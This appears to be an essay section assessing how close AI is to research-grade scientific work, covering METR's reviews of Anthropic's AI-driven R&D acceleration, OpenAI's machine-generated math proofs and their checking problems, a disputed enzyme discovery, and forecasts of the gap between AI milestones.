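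Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents provided most of the working hours, but high-level planning made up very little of what they wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. This system isn't research-grade, because people have to define its tasks.

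Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, an index that rates each kind of research task from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

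The rise is striking, but the exact share is hard to interpret. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The share also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If the remaining 74% takes most of the time or contains the important decisions, leading the other 26% may not speed up research much.

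Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It also found that Claude could match skilled people at well-specified experiments but was much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic's August result with automated alignment researchers fits this description, because the agents beat experienced researchers' ideas on a goal the company had set.

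AI may also be improving quickly at scientific tasks outside AI research. R&D World reports Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which agents do scientific work on a computer. Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%. The standard errors are about four points per model, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. But like most such tests, it doesn't measure whether agents can choose the task themselves.

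### METR's two checks on Anthropic

METR has checked Anthropic's account of its research twice. In one review, METR (2026) examined the section of a February risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

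The second check lasted 11 weeks, from August to October. Anthropic gave the researchers data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and let them interview about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

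This was more than many people expected. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that six weeks earlier the company had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

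Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company said it didn't want to help other developers go faster.

In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If 12 times the labour produced 1.9 times the progress, the λ in Ord's growth equation would be about 0.26, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.44 implied by Forethought's 2024 interviews. But people are bad at estimating their own productivity, and the best model was available for only part of the year. If AI made employees only three times as productive, λ would be about 0.58.

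METR's findings are about people who use AI as an assistant, so they don't show that many weak systems can replace a strong researcher. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The findings matter for the delay because faster research brings the next system sooner. If research-grade AI were four years away at the old pace, it would be 2.1 years away at 1.9 times that pace, 2.9 years away at 1.4 times, and 3.6 years away at 1.1 times. These figures assume that research taste improves as fast as test scores do. METR's result can't show whether it does, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify.

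### Papers, proofs and an enzyme

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. The agents failed the most natural test of research-grade ability, which is whether experts accept the work, though two projects are a small sample and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question.

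AI has done far better in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, so the company claims some success on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

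These results seem to come more from a strong model than from a huge number of copies. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the total is $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

Checking has been slower. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these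 normal in advanced mathematics.

The worry about matching statements and proofs was reasonable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

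In late October, OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The third result is a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has kept that proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

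Mathematicians complain that many AI-written papers are almost impossible to follow. Even if a proof is correct, other people can't easily build on it if nobody understands it. AI has probably reached research-grade ability in parts of mathematics if that only requires results that are true and new. If experts also have to understand and use the work, it is too early to tell whether most of these manuscripts qualify.

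In biology, people disagree about who discovered a new enzyme system. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped to discover it. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The result may well be real, but it is weak evidence that Claude can do research-grade work if the scientists had already found the important part.

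### Forecasts of the interval

Most forecasts give a date for a single milestone, but a few give dates for two, so we can calculate the interval between them. One is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Another comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and we use its forecasts as of July 2026. We can also extend the trend in task length that Clark describes.

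| Source | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI better than any human coder (March 2027) | AI better than any human AI researcher (September 2027) | 6 months |
| OpenAI's targets | research intern (September 2026) | automated researcher (March 2028) | 18 months |
| Clark's trend, continued | one-hour tasks | thousand-hour tasks | 3 to 3.3 years |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" (August 2028) | "first general AI system" (October 2032) | about 4 years |

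None of the four runs from AI with an ordinary adult's full range of abilities to AI that can do a scientist's work, so none directly forecasts the delay. The two shortest begin with AI that is already useful in research.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, but they make algorithmic progress only about four times as fast, because coding soon stops being the main bottleneck. The best human researchers remain useful for their research taste until AI acquires that too. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts call the first milestone the automated coder and treat research taste as a separate skill for AI to learn. Forecasts of the interval after that milestone are therefore largely guesses about how quickly AI will learn research taste.

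There is a little evidence that AI can judge research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas that somebody has already written down is only a small part of research taste.

Since METR's report, some people have come to expect an even earlier date. Zvi writes that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

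OpenAI's 18 months is a target the company set for itself, so it may be optimistic. It's also unclear how much research taste the automated researcher will need, because OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, and people could still choose the questions. The company doesn't say how many copies it expects to run.

The figure for Clark's trend assumes that task length keeps growing eight- to tenfold a year. AI passed one hour around the beginning of 2025, so at that rate it would reach a thousand hours in 2028. That is about six months of full-time work, roughly the length of a small research project. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* more cautiously suggests that agents may match people on months-long research projects in under a decade if trends hold. Both extrapolations are about a single agent, so they need no assumption about copies, but both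 treat long research projects as similar to the shorter tasks in METR's tests. That similarity is doubtful because a bad choice of question can waste months without causing any visible error.

The Metaculus questions were not designed to measure the delay. The second requires the AI, among other things, to assemble a complicated model car, which most scientists never need to do. Neither question depends on research taste or the number of AI copies.

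Subtracting one median date from another can also misrepresent the delay that forecasters expect. Suppose three forecasters expect the first milestone in 2027, 2028 and 2033, and the second in 2037, 2029 and 2034, respectively. The median dates, 2028 and 2034, are six years apart, but two of the three forecasters expect a gap of just one year. To find out how long a delay people expect, we would have to ask them directly.

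The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts about a much more demanding milestone, AGI, which it defines as requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

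We can't use this forecast to estimate the delay, because its definition of human-level AI already includes scientists' work. AI that met the definition would be better than most researchers at their own jobs, which presumably requires good research taste in every field. By that definition, AI scientists can't arrive after human-level AI, and in fields such as mathematics they might arrive decades before it.
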